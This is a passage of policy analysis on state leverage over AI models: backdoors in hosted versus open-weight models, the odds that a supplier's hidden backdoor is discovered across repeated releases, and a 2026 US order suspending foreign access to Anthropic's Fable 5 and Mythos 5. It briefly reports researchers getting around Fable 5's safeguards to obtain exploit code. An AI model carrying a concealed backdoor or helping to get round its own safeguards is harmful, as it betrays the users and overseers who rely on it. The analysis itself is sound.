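Crypto AG had to take its H-460s back to the factory to fit a new readable cipher, but the operator of a hosted model can make a similar replacement without the customer sending anything back. A publisher can't recall an open-weight model because it doesn't know who holds copies and can't delete them. It can only release a new version and hope that users install it.

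A downloaded copy that nobody updates keeps its backdoor unless fine-tuning removes it, which helps an attacker. But the copy also remains available as evidence, and researchers in 2030 could examine weights from 2025 with methods that do not exist yet. The operator of a hosted model, however, may hold the only copy and can delete it.

The NSA intended its HC-500 algorithm to last at least twenty years, but AI suppliers now replace models within months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, in June 2026 and released its successor, Mythos 5.1, that September.

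No government appears to have published figures on how often its ministries change models, so the pace of releases is only a rough guide. State programmes do switch base models, as Singapore's SEA-LION did, but users who have downloaded an older version can keep it.

A hosted model may change without any decision by the user. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions software that automatically switches to the latest model. The firm advises companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings to find out which models their systems call. A ministry with such software could soon be using a different model from the one it carefully tested.

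Frequent replacement lets a supplier correct a backdoor that worked badly, but the supplier must also hide the new version successfully each time. If every version had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that testers would catch at least one of ten would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

One discovery would probably also lead researchers to re-examine the other nine, and if the weights were public, the supplier could not stop them.

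### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government that can give orders to the operator of a hosted model also has power over foreign users without any backdoor, because it can order the operator to cut them off. The United States did this in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to about 50 organisations for defensive computer security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

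The Commerce Department issued the order in a confidential letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" notice, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for an export. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. According to Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

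The order's legality is unclear. A foreign user of Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the weights, so Harvard Law Review doubts that access counts as an export of the technology. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can use large numbers of answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. A 23 June lawsuit challenged the department's position.

Sending the weights abroad would more clearly be an export, but the same rules exempt software that has already circulated widely. The American government might be able to stop a company from publishing its next open-weight model, but it would have much more trouble controlling one that was already public. No order could delete the copies on other governments' computers.

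The government's motive appears to have been security, not a dispute with any foreign country. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same, but it ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

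In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of Congress described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the wider American AI industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 for what his letter called "certain trusted partners" (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). These were mainly large American companies and government agencies, whose foreign employees could also use the model. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic started restoring access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted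 partners.

### How other governments reacted

The European Commission objected within two days. Euronews reported its position in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also urged Europe to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

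Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but thought countries would be at fault if they did not diversify afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that India would also raise the matter through diplomatic channels (*US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, 2026). India had joined the programme through which Anthropic supplied its models for cyber defence only weeks earlier.

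In Britain's House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked the government whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not address the security question directly but stressed the need for British AI capabilities. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cited an unnamed source in reporting that Britain had asked Washington for an exemption and learned that it had "zero chance".

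Leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under such a plan, Washington would presumably still have a large say in who counted as trusted.

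The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Fable 5 and preferred to secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Open weights would be the easiest protection against a sudden suspension, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing them.

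The order resembled the CIA's "denial operation" of the 1950s and 1960s more than the later sale of rigged machines. In both cases, the United States tried to keep a strong product out of foreign hands, which gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. By contrast, an intelligence service that wanted to read a ministry's prompts for years would need the ministry to keep trusting the supplier. A government can't easily pursue both aims with the same product. Even a short suspension for an unrelated reason may persuade a foreign ministry to move its most sensitive work to its own computers.

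In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. British officials were still worried in September, when Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test the model before release, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but nobody had confirmed this, and the institute had received OpenAI's Astra model in advance.
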